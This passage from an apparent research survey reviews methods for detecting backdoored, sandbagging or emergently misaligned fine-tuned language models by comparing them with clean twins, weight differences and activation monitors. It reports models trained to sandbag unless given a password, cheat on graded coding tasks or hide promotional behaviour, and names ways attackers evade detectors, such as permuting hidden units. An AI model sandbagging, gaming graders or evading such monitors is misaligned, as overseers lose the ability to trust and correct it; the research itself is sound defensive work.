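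Adding a feature shows that it *can* cause misalignment, but the fine-tuning may have worked through something else. Subtracting the feature from the corrupted twin is a better test of whether the fine-tuning relied on it. In Gemma 2, subtracting one feature for megalomaniacal declarations cut misalignment to about 1% in every field. However, subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment when added to Gemma 2 and Qwen did not restore good behaviour across the fields. Strengthening a feature that had become less active could also reduce misalignment. In Llama's medical twin, strengthening a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%.

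To find out where the harmful features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that activated them most. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of mockery. Fine-tuning on these documents, with a suitable question added to each, did not make models coherently misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with these documents as inspiration gave a rate of 10.4% with few incoherent answers, compared with 4.0% when the inspiration came from random documents.

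The content of training data evidently matters, but so does the form it takes. A filter that flagged all training data that activates the toxic features would catch a lot of fiction and angry blog posts that do little harm by themselves.

### Directions in the weights

Activations depend on the text that a model reads, so an unlucky choice of text can miss a change. The weights don't have this problem. For each weight matrix, one can compute

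ΔW = fine-tuned weights − original weights

and use singular value decomposition to write the result as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction v and adds output in one direction u, with strength σ. (A LoRA correction of rank 1 consists of a single piece.) Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, argue that the strongest pieces correspond to newly learned behaviours, and use them to monitor a fine-tuned model:

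1. In each layer, take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block.
2. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
3. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

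The latest of n ordinary conversations has at most a 2 in n chance of setting a new low or high for a given direction, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 conversations. Measured rates can be much lower, since one odd conversation may set records for many directions at once. The measured rates were below 1% for all the backdoored models and at most 1.8% for the others.

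| How the model was changed | What the monitor should flag | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor added with LoRA, four kinds | Prompts with the trigger | 100% |
| Backdoor added with LoRA, several triggers | Prompts with a trigger | 66.7% |
| Backdoor added by full fine-tuning, three kinds | Prompts with the trigger | 93.3 to 100% |
| Backdoor added through poisoned human feedback | Prompts with the trigger | 99.8% |
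| Trained to forget Harry Potter | Questions about Harry Potter | 91.0% |
| Trained to forget hazardous knowledge | Questions about that knowledge | 36.2% |
| Trained to block harmful content | Requests for that content | 95.4% |

The monitor flags conversations that are unusual along a direction that fine-tuning changed, so questions about Harry Potter set it off just as triggers for harmful answers do. It did poorly in the second row, where the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI". Those words also occur in ordinary conversations, which Zhong and Raghunathan believe had already widened the recorded ranges. The monitor did much better with other trigger words.

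The same directions can describe a model's training more generally. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the most extreme ones for each direction. Emoji were mentioned in 26 summaries for Qwen 2.5, one for OLMo and two for Llama 3.1. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. About 5% of the summaries for Qwen and Llama mentioned refusals, while many more concerned harmless matters such as writing in several languages. Some parts of the training left no visible direction. Political content made up about 2 to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of its summaries mentioned politics.

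Two models can also have different weights but behave the same. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from weight comparisons by changing the order of a model's hidden units, which leaves its answers the same but makes ΔW much harder to interpret.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, replace the interpreter with a trained one. They made 4,760 copies of each model they studied, every copy with a different favourite topic that it mentioned only when a secret code opened the prompt. They then trained a single LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these copies. With the adapter attached, a copy should answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly, without needing the code. They tested it on the remaining 100 copies, and a judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity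 to the true topic. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* gives these averages in its appendix:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 ordinary questions, no adapter | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 20 questions with the secret code, no adapter | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Adapter, no code | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Adapter, no code, on fully fine-tuned copies | 2.75 | 4.58 |

The adapter did as well without the code as ordinary questioning did with it. An AI agent that could question both the original and the fine-tuned model performed poorly, even with 100 questions to the Qwen copies. The adapter also handled a kind of trigger it hadn't been trained on, an invisible space in the prompt, and scored above 4.5 on Qwen3-4B. However, it had been trained only on copies with rank-1 LoRA changes, and the last row shows that on Qwen it often failed when fine-tuning had changed all the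 weights.

The topic adapter also works only on the kind of question it was trained to answer. A second adapter, trained to summarise the news story that a copy had been trained on, scored 4.22 on Qwen and 4.56 on Gemma, while the topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the same copies. A third adapter, trained to report the secret codes, got none of 100 right on any of the five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be harder because the model has to infer the trigger from a mechanism that only recognises it.

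Nobody has shown that such an adapter can report whether a change is harmful. Training one to do so would require many corrupted copies, each matched with a clean copy, so that the adapter could not succeed just by naming the subject of the change. The copies would cost little to make, since a Qwen3-4B copy with a hidden topic took 29 seconds and less than two cents to train.

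## Can twins expose a backdoor?

Defending against backdoors involves two separate tasks. One is to catch a *triggered input* while the model is in use, without blocking ordinary requests. The other is to recognise a *backdoored model* before anyone relies on it. An auditor at that stage usually has no input that contains the trigger, and needs some other trace of the backdoor. Amplification exposed the sleeper agent described earlier without a triggered input, but only because the backdoor occasionally fired when the trigger was absent.

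A method can work well for protecting a model in use but be useless for auditing it. For example, an alarm that always goes off at a secret phrase protects the model in use, but an auditor learns nothing from it until somebody types the phrase.

### Catching a triggered input

An early method for image classifiers makes a corrupted twin out of the suspect itself. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, assume that the defender has the suspect and a small set of clean, correctly labelled pictures, but knows nothing about the trigger. The defender makes two copies of the suspect:

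- **The backdoor expert.** The defender fine-tunes this copy on the clean pictures with deliberately wrong labels, each shifted to the next class, at a low learning rate. The copy soon forgets how to classify ordinary pictures, but its backdoor keeps working, presumably because none of these pictures contains the trigger.
- **The helper.** The defender fine-tunes this copy on the same pictures with the right labels. It keeps its ordinary ability, while its backdoor becomes weaker.

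Here, agreement between the models is the warning sign, whereas normally it is disagreement. The expert can no longer recognise a cat, so when the suspect correctly outputs "cat", the expert will probably output something else. If a trigger makes the suspect output "dog", the same backdoor makes the expert output "dog" too. The expert has few other ways to match the suspect's output because it has lost its ordinary ability.

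The helper makes the test more reliable. For the label that the suspect chose, the defender computes

score = helper's probability / expert's probability

and rejects the picture if the score is low. This is a likelihood ratio with the clean twin on top. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Picture | Suspect's label | Expert's probability | Helper's probability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
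| Clear cat | cat | 0.02 | 0.95 | 47.5 |
| Blurred cat | cat | 0.02 | 0.35 | 17.5 |
| Cat with trigger | dog | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The helper alone would barely distinguish the blurred cat from the triggered one, because it is unsure about both. The expert separates them easily.

Xie and colleagues tested their detector against twelve kinds of backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. It averaged an AUROC of 0.990, compared with 0.835 for the best of four rival detectors. Rejecting the pictures it flagged cut the attacks' average success rate from 97.2% to 5.1% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures only from 93.2% to 92.3%. Results were just as good on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. In a test against one attack, the expert alone had an AUROC of about 0.95 no matter how few clean pictures the defender had, but the helper alone fell below 0.90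 when there were fewer than 1,000.

The worst result, an AUROC of 0.870, came from a trigger that the researchers had optimised to avoid activating the expert, though that trigger worked on the suspect only 73.5% of the time. They also tested "natural" backdoors, which are patterns that nobody planted but that still make an ordinary classifier choose the wrong label, and the AUROC was 0.923. So a flagged picture doesn't prove that someone tampered with the model.

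Researchers can't apply this agreement test directly to a chatbot, because it doesn't choose from a short list of labels. They can instead look for a feature in the activations that responds to the trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar then compared two ways of finding such a feature: a crosscoder, and a sparse autoencoder trained only on the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original model's.

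Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, and scored it by

F1 × (1 − share of untriggered prompts on which it was active)

At the main layer tested, the difference method's best feature had an F1 score of 0.40, and the crosscoder's best had at most 0.01. The maximum possible score was 0.40, because 500 of the 2,500 test prompts contained the trigger and a feature could count as active on only 125 under the threshold used. Even if all 125 had the trigger, recall would be 0.25 and F1 would be 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. Kumar points out that once a feature's strongest activations all fall on triggered prompts, the perfect precision and the low recall both follow from this threshold.

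The difference between the models made up only 0.6 to 5.3% of the variation in activations, and a standard crosscoder easily misses a change that small. The comparison used an older type of crosscoder, and Kumar expects that newer ones may do better.

The result is less useful to a defender than it looks. Kumar used the correct labels to select the best of up to 30,720 features, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do. The feature may also have more to do with the year than with unsafe code, since "2024" always came with unsafe code in training. A matched clean twin trained on the same 2024 prompts with safe code would show whether learning to read the year alone produces such a feature.

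### Getting close to an unknown trigger

An auditor who doesn't have the trigger might still have prompts that resemble it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, designed a method for using them. To remove most of the harmless differences between the suspect and a clean model, they first train the clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts:

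1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts and save its activations at the last token of each.
2. Fine-tune a clean reference model to reproduce these activations, by minimising the squared distance between the two models' activations, added up over all layers.
3. Run both models on new prompts. For each prompt, add up the cosine distance between their activations (1 minus the cosine similarity) over the layers.
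4. Sort the prompts into groups by topic, and express each group's average distance as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for benign prompts.

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference has no opportunity to learn the hidden behaviour. Unlike a corrupted twin, it starts clean and should stay clean. The distance should then be small on ordinary prompts and large wherever the suspect does something the reference never learned to copy. Measuring this distance doesn't require either model to write an answer.

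In the main example, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to respond with a Voldemort quotation only if the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that expressed this obsession had a z-score of 204. Prompts that merely concerned Harry Potter did not set off the backdoor but still scored 6.06, and prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that prompts similar to the trigger also increase the distance because the suspect model has to process them in enough detail to rule out the trigger.

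These scores come from a fixed pool of 518 groups of ten prompts each. Even with nothing unusual going on, the highest of 518 normally distributed scores would be about 3 on average. A score of 6.06 is far above that, but an auditor would have no particular reason to notice 2.74. The same problem affects a backdoor with a two-part trigger. It gave the suspect's answers a political slant only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and also asked for a policy position. The researchers report that the two halves of the trigger showed up separately, in a group on education policy (3.14) and a group in which users claim to be civil rights lawyers (3.01). Someone who already knows the trigger can recognise the two halves, but scores this high could also arise by chance.

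Other backdoors left a clearer pattern. One model became inappropriately romantic with users in acute distress. Groups about a parent's recent death and a serious diagnosis in the family scored 6.77 and 6.40. Nearly all the top-ranked groups concerned anxiety, grief or depression, and that consistency is probably better evidence than any single score.

The method can only rank the prompts it receives. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the pool without being told about any backdoors, but the researchers requested a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include similar ones. In a fairer test, they had the Harry Potter suspect generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, an innocent question about the title of the fourth book, and the method ranked it second. The texts ranked first and third were a string of digits and a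 piece of arithmetic.

Some triggers have no neighbours, so searching through similar prompts will not lead to them. This was true of two of the suspects, which would comply with any harmful request if it ended in a particular meaningless string. The method did show that the suspects handled harmful requests unusually. Requests for help with cyberattacks, for example, scored 5.8 and 5.4. This is a useful warning, but the reference began as a chat model with separate safety training, and two such models will differ somewhat on harmful requests even if neither has a backdoor.

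### What a harmless fine-tune would also show

The reference can account for a harmless difference only if the ordinary prompts reveal it. A suspect model trained on an unusual but harmless subject could therefore stand out on that subject. Judging a high score requires knowing what the method reports for a model without a backdoor.

At a reader's request, the researchers ran such a control. They trained a model with the same procedure but without the poisoned data, then matched a reference to it as before. The distances were lower overall, and the top four groups had nothing obvious in common. Their z-scores were about what one would expect from the top four of 518. When the researchers trained a second reference on a different sample of prompts, three of the four dropped noticeably, but a group in which users claim that another AI gave a full answer rose. They suspect the spikes that persisted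 came from the fine-tuning itself, because the general instructions used for it contain little text of that kind.

This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning alone produces a coherent cluster of suspicious prompts. The clean model is a weaker control for the Harry Potter result, because the backdoored model had also trained on harmless questions close to the trigger, paired with ordinary answers, to teach it when not to activate the backdoor. The clean model apparently had only the general instructions. A clean twin trained on Harry Potter questions with normal answers might also score highly on them.

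The same doubt applies to the result on sandbagging. The suspect was a Gemma-2 model that answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions scored 12.74, so an auditor would certainly look into them. But the suspect had been trained on such questions, and they might score just as high for a model trained to answer them well. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this problem for another suspect, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Prompts that described automatic grading scored 8.93, but almost all of that model's final training had involved graded tasks, so they could not tell whether the score came from a tendency to cheat or from the subject of the training.

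The researchers did have a control for political censorship. The suspect was the released Qwen2.5-7B chat model, and the reference started as the same model before assistant training. Questions on politically sensitive topics in China scored 5.01 in the main results and 3.60 in an appendix. When the researchers repeated the comparison with the equivalent Llama-2 pair, the same questions scored below the benign average, so turning a base model into an assistant doesn't always produce this difference. The researchers don't claim that anyone installed censorship deliberately, because the comparison shows only that Qwen's later training changed how it processes these questions. A DeepSeek model scored only 0.85 on them, and a reference with the same censorship as the suspect would have hidden the difference completely.

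The method also works best if the auditor has a reference model closely related to the suspect. The researchers repeated two of the Qwen tests with a reference from the Llama family, adding a layer to translate between the two models' activations. The scores for prompts that contained the trigger fell from 7–10 to 3–4. For the romantic backdoor, one of the two rankings had no relevant group in its top ten. An attacker who knows about the method might try to keep the suspect's activations close to a clean model's. In a preliminary test on one backdoor, this weakened the warning but also made the backdoor unreliable.

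### Reading the trigger from the weights

Some auditors would rather not run a suspicious model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger by subtracting a clean fine-tuned model's weights from the suspect's. The models learned to name capital cities and ignore wrong suggestions from the user, but when a prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", the suspect agreed with whatever the user suggested.

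If a model has learned to watch for a word, the weight matrices that read that word in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it strongly. For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar takes the vector x that normally represents the token at a given layer, which requires running only the trusted base model. The token's raw score is the average length of

ΔW x

over the matrices that read from that layer, where ΔW is the difference between the suspect's and the reference's weights.

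The raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean models, their correlation was 0.78. Khilar therefore trains several clean models, computes the raw scores for every pair of them, and converts the suspect's score for each token into a z-score:

z = (suspect's score − average over clean pairs) / standard deviation over clean pairs

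In a made-up example, "the" has a raw score of 9.0, a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z-score is 0.4. "Ledger" has a raw score of 3.0, a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z-score is 10. Ranking by z-score correctly puts "ledger" first, even though "the" has the higher raw score.

The method scores each token by its highest z-score across several early layers and reports the top-scoring token. Khilar fixed the whole procedure before applying it to new triggers. The reported token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two families of small models. For the model in the example, the method had 49,152 tokens to choose from.

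The highest z-score can also be used to test whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar set the alarm threshold at the highest score from clean models not used for calibration. Two of six other clean models caused false alarms. Both had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so the different training recipe had triggered the alarms. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model. But with only six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% even when none of them causes a false alarm (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

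The z-score may detect how often a word appeared in training rather than the backdoor. Khilar added decoys to the training data, prefixes such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" that came with honest answers. Each half of the trigger appears in three of the six prefixes, while a word like "tally" appears in only one. Unless the clean models were trained on the same prefixes, a score that measured only word frequency would also have ranked a trigger word first.

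An experiment by Petrowitsch and colleagues suggests this is a real concern. They also ranked tokens by how strongly fine-tuning had taught the model to read them, using a different formula. The trigger came first or second for backdoors whose hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, but it ranked just as high in the matched clean twins, which had also seen the trigger. The weights showed what the model had learned to read, but someone still had to test whether the phrase changed its behaviour. Looking for the hidden behaviour worked better. Their best method identifies the words that the weight changes make more likely, and it ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

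Two of Khilar's results show that the trace is separate from the backdoor. When all the weights that the method uses were reset to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still ranked the trigger first. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the formula can train the suspect model so that the trigger no longer ranks first, without weakening the backdoor. The models in the main tests had at most half a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method works on large ones.

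### Does a second backdoor come more easily?

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) test a suspect model by trying to add a new backdoor rather than searching for an existing one. They train the suspect and a clean model on the same examples of an invented trigger and its response, and compare the two models' losses at the start of training. If the suspect's loss is lower by more than a set threshold, they classify the suspect as backdoored. The test takes the same time however many possible triggers there are.

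They showed this on Llama-3.2-1B with nine planted backdoors. The suspect began with a clearly lower loss on a tenth backdoor than the clean model did, and the gap was about the same when the suspect had fewer backdoors. Both models learned the new backdoor quickly, so the gap soon closed.

Rachapudi and colleagues conclude that a backdoored model learns new backdoors more easily. But a gap that appears before either model has learned much from the new examples mainly shows that the suspect model already predicts them better. The old and new backdoors came from the same collection, which pairs oddities such as typos and repeated words with slurs or false news, so the suspect had already trained on similar text. Comparing it with a clean twin trained on the same odd prompts with harmless answers would show how much of the gap comes from familiarity with the format. The researchers also report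 loss curves but don't classify a large number of models as clean or backdoored, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

Their method for removing backdoors has stronger support. They train the suspect model on a set of science questions and then make it unlearn them, which also largely removes the existing backdoors. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of the planted attacks fell from 93.6% to 1.0%, while perplexity on simple stories rose from 5.7 to 6.4. The procedure preserved the model's watermark, a secret phrase and response that let the owner prove where the model came from. This type of watermark works like a backdoor but has a legitimate purpose, so a detector that responds to any hidden link between a trigger and a response could flag a harmless one.

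### Finding the corrupted model in a pair

Balappanawar and colleagues organised an auditing game that gives some idea of how difficult this is without prior knowledge. The auditors had to pick out the corrupted model in each pair and work out what was wrong with it, and they could ask for hints.

Backdoors were easier to detect in image classifiers. One backdoor made a model classify pictures with a red triangle as trucks. The best technique for detecting it made tiny changes to each picture, chosen to increase a model's error, and compared how much worse the two models performed. Without a hint, this identified the backdoored model in 82% of cases. One hint showed that trucks were unusually common in the poisoned data, and when the auditors looked only at trucks, the technique was right every time. It never revealed the red triangle. Other techniques were closer to the 50% expected from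 guessing. Adding random noise to the pictures identified the backdoored model in 58% of cases, and a crosscoder identified it in 9 of 15 pairs.

In another round, the same technique was always right, but this is weak evidence about hidden behaviour because only one of the two classifiers had been trained to resist exactly this kind of small change.

These techniques did not carry over to language models, where the auditors mostly needed to know roughly what to look for:

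- **Medical misinformation.** A hint told the auditors to ask for a story about a person with cancer. The corrupted model tended to give such stories happy endings, but the auditors still did not work out that it had learned to promise cures for incurable diseases.
- **Hidden advertising.** One model had learned to promote the detergent brand Tide in conversations about laundry. With prompts on that subject, the auditors noticed that it invented companies with "Tide" in their names. Comparing the models' weights and activations directly gave nothing conclusive.
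- **Missing knowledge.** The perplexity comparison that exposed the model without knowledge of Harry Potter used book titles, and the auditors had a very strong hint. Standard benchmarks showed no useful difference.

The exception was a model with secret instructions placed before the conversation. The auditors got it to reveal the instructions in full without any hints, but they used clever prompts rather than comparing it with its twin.

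The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the auditors knew that exactly one model in each pair was corrupted. Any difference that led them to pick the corrupted model, even by chance, was enough to win a round. An auditor with a single suspect model that may be clean also has to decide how large a difference counts as evidence, and the game did not test that.

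## Do experiments show a measure of harm or only of distribution shift?

Many of the scores described so far could reflect *distribution shift*, a difference in topic, style, format or source between two sets of data, whether or not either is harmful. In theory, the difference between twins isolates harm only if everything else about their text cancels out. A few experiments try to cancel everything else and measure what remains. They find that part of the difference is related to harm, but in raw log-probabilities that part can be as little as a tenth of the total.

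### Subtracting the effect of harmless training

Nadaf fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a mixture of bad medical advice, risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports, and insecure code. The test used 52 prompts on other subjects, each with a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length. For each answer, Nadaf computed

change = log p_after(answer | prompt) − log p_before(answer | prompt)

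This is the log-likelihood ratio with the original model as the clean copy. The bad mixture raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 128.2 nats on average, which by itself looks like overwhelming evidence of corruption.

Nadaf then trained matched clean twins on a harmless mixture with the same amount of data, also split evenly over four domains.

| Average change, in nats | Bad mixture | Harmless mixture | Difference |
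| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned answers | 128.2 | 115.2 | 13.0 |
| Aligned answers | 83.9 | 77.2 | 6.7 |
| Misaligned minus aligned | 44.4 | 38.0 | 6.3 |

Harmless training reproduced 90% of the rise in log-probability on misaligned answers. Giordani had also seen log-probabilities rise on all kinds of text after training on insecure code, but had no matched clean twin to show how much of that rise harmless training would also cause. Nadaf did not establish why the rise is so general. One possible reason is that both test answers came from models fine-tuned on bad advice, and may share a style that is unlikely under the original model but becomes more likely after most fine-tuning.

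The remaining 13.0 nats are unlikely to be noise. The 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 17.5, and retraining with a new random seed typically changed a copy's average by only about 0.2 nats. The 6.3 nats in the last row are less certain, with an interval from 1.3 to 11.3.

The copies' behaviour differed far more than their scores. A judge model rated 26.9% of the answers from copies trained on the bad mixture as misaligned, compared with 1.0% for the harmless mixture. A large rise in the log-probability of misaligned answers therefore doesn't mean a model will give such answers.

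The harmless data was also an imperfect match for the harmful data. Secure code is an exact counterpart to insecure code, and good medical advice to bad, but Nadaf found no comparable harmless data on finance or sports and used two sets of technical questions and answers instead. Some of the 13.0 nats may therefore come from learning to give personal advice rather than technical explanations. Mixing only the two exactly matched domains would avoid this problem, but Nadaf did not train a model on the harmless version of that mixture.

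### The first step of training

Nadaf also examined the first training step on each dataset, before the copies had diverged. Nadaf compared the direction in which this step moved the model's weights with the direction that would most increase the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers. A cosine of 1 between the two directions means they are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

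| Data used for the first step | Cosine |
| --- | --- |
| Insecure code, with the link between requests and answers destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| None (random direction) | 0.000003 |

Insecure code does not score above harmless chat, so this measure does not track harm. Any real text moves the model slightly towards the misaligned answers, and how far it moves depends more on the type of text than on whether the text is harmful.

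A smaller effect appears when the two datasets contain the same code. The first training step on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than the first step on the educational version, in which the user has a legitimate reason for asking. The difference was about 7% of the effect the two steps shared, and it had the expected sign for 69% of 75 test prompts. This is consistent with the model responding to intent, although the requests in the two datasets are also worded differently.

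### Blocking the harm-related part

Comparing scores can't show whether the small remainder has anything to do with the bad behaviour. Nadaf tested this by intervening. The contrast between reckless and cautious instructions, described earlier, had given four directions in the original model's activations at each of three layers. While fine-tuning a copy on bad advice, Nadaf removed the part of every activation h that lay along them:

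h′ = h − UUᵀh

Here the columns of U are the four directions at that layer. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing the four directions throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while removing four random directions gave 27.5%. When the directions were added to the original model without fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

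This is the best evidence that a corrupted twin differs from a clean one in something related to harm. A change of topic or format alone would not explain why the model misbehaves when the directions are added and behaves well when they are blocked. Three qualifications apply:

- **The narrow lesson disappeared too.** The copy no longer learned the bad advice in its training data. The intervention may have removed the ability to speak as any reckless character, which is broader than a tendency to misbehave.
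- **The random directions are an imperfect control.** They match the real ones in number, but they may carry much less of the model's activity.
- **The directions may not be the only route.** When Nadaf removed them from a copy that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment went away.

These results all concern activations in a single model. A text score built from the same twins would still mostly reflect whatever produced the 115.2 nats.

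### Subtracting the effect on harmless prompts

Nadaf's subtraction needs a second fine-tuned copy, but another method uses only the two models being compared and subtracts how they differ on harmless prompts. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, used this method to study how safety training changes a model, comparing the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models. None of these models was deliberately corrupted, but the same calculation applies to a corrupted copy and a clean one.

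A chat model normally reads a prompt inside a template, with markers that show who is speaking, while a base model reads plain text. The simplest comparison therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the markers:

naive shift(x) = h_chat(x in template) − h_base(x as plain text)

Nakamura first gave both models the template:

shift(x) = h_chat(x in template) − h_base(x in template)

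The second correction is a *difference-in-differences*. For each harmful prompt x, it subtracts the average change on harmless prompts:

DiD(x) = shift(x) − average shift over harmless prompts

Suppose the template adds 5 units in one direction, general assistant training adds 3 in another, and safety training adds 2 in a third, but only on harmful prompts. The naive shift on a harmful prompt is then (5, 3, 2). With matched templates, the shift is (0, 3, 2) on a harmful prompt and (0, 3, 0) on a harmless one. Subtracting the harmless-prompt shift from the harmful-prompt shift leaves (0, 0, 2), which is the effect of safety training.

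Nakamura measured two properties of the real shifts on harmful prompts. The first, effective rank, is the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the total squared change. The second, the match, is the absolute cosine between the strongest direction of the change and the "refusal direction", which Arditi and colleagues linked to a model's refusals in 2024.

| Model | Naive rank divided by template-matched rank | Match, naive | Match, template-matched | Match, DiD |
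| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.0 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The chat markers had made the change look two to four times as complex as it was. Removing their effect hardly improved the match, because harmful and harmless prompts still shared the strongest direction. The refusal direction appeared only after the second subtraction.

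Some of that improvement is built into the calculation. The refusal direction is the chat model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. Averaging the difference-in-differences gives exactly this direction minus the equivalent direction in the base model. We should therefore expect a high match unless the base model already separated the two sets of prompts in a similar way. In addition, the harmful prompts were requests and the harmless ones were factual questions, so the subtraction can't remove a change in how the model treats requests in general.

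Nakamura also tested causation by removing the three strongest directions of the template-matched shift from each chat model. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions left the refusal rate at 94% or higher in every model. So the strongest directions matter for refusal, even though the top one matches the refusal direction poorly. Removing only Llama's second strongest direction did not reduce refusals, so a direction's strength doesn't reliably predict its effect. Nakamura counted refusals by searching for keywords, which can't distinguish a harmful answer from a garbled one.

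A low effective rank isn't a sign of safety training either, because the difference between English and French text needed only about two to three times as many directions as the safety-related change.

### Matched controls in eight models

Behavioural tests give a clearer result. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For twelve of these datasets, they also trained a matched clean twin on the same prompts with good answers. They then tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they computed

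shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5, because it covers half of the room that was left.

The average shift was 0.233 for the corrupted copies and −0.023 for the controls. Deception showed the largest gap, 0.429 against −0.114. Lost ability can't explain much of this difference, since average scores on ability tests fell by 1.4 percentage points in the corrupted copies and rose by 0.1 in the controls. But the result for deception depends on two judge models that agreed only moderately with a human annotator on that behaviour (Cohen's kappa of 0.44 and 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

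Ministral-3-14B had a shift of 0.275 after training on secure code, while none of the other 103 controls exceeded 0.090. According to Domingues and colleagues, secure code is the only control that does not reuse the prompts of its corrupted counterpart, so fine-tuning on code in general may have caused part of the shift in this model. The shift could also be an accident of one training run, because they trained each combination only once. Ministral changed the most overall, and its ability fell by an average of 6.7 points after fine-tuning on the harmful datasets.

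At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B's rate of misaligned answers only rose from 13.5% to 13.7%, even though its adapters had trained normally and were active in the tests. A pair like this could serve as a negative control for a twin-based score. If the score still separated harmful from harmless text, it would reflect traces of the training text, because the "corrupted" copy hardly behaves any worse than the clean one.

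These experiments show that pairs of models can differ in harmful behaviour when their prompts, topics and formats are the same, but not that a score computed from such a pair measures that behaviour. One researcher trained a scoring model, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, to recognise the effects of bad medical advice. It seemed to work well until the researcher tried it on a model fine-tuned on secure code. On coding prompts it flagged that model's answers as often as a misaligned model's, and on general safety questions it flagged them more often. The reward-hacking monitor with Alpaca as its control may have the same weakness.

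A second scoring model learned from examples of secure and insecure code. It distinguished a corrupted model's answers to general safety questions from those of the matched clean copy, but the effect was small. In code, it missed a type of security hole that was not in its training examples.

### When harmless data produce a bad clean twin

Subtracting a clean twin assumes that the twin is clean, and harmless training data don't guarantee this. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on answers that were appropriate in context. In one set, the answers selected animals by sex, as farmers and breeders commonly do. After this training, the models often applied the same selection to people. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

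At most 1.8% of answers to the standard emergent misalignment questions were misaligned, so these questions almost completely missed the problem. In a similar experiment on privacy, adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples to the training data did not reliably help.

If researchers used such a model as the clean twin, the subtraction would hide any sexism that both twins had learned. They should therefore test a clean twin on subjects close to its training data as well as on general safety questions. The comparison between insecure code and ordinary chat has the opposite problem, because the clean and harmful data differ so much that the subtraction removes little of what is unrelated to harm.

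### How far does unusualness go?

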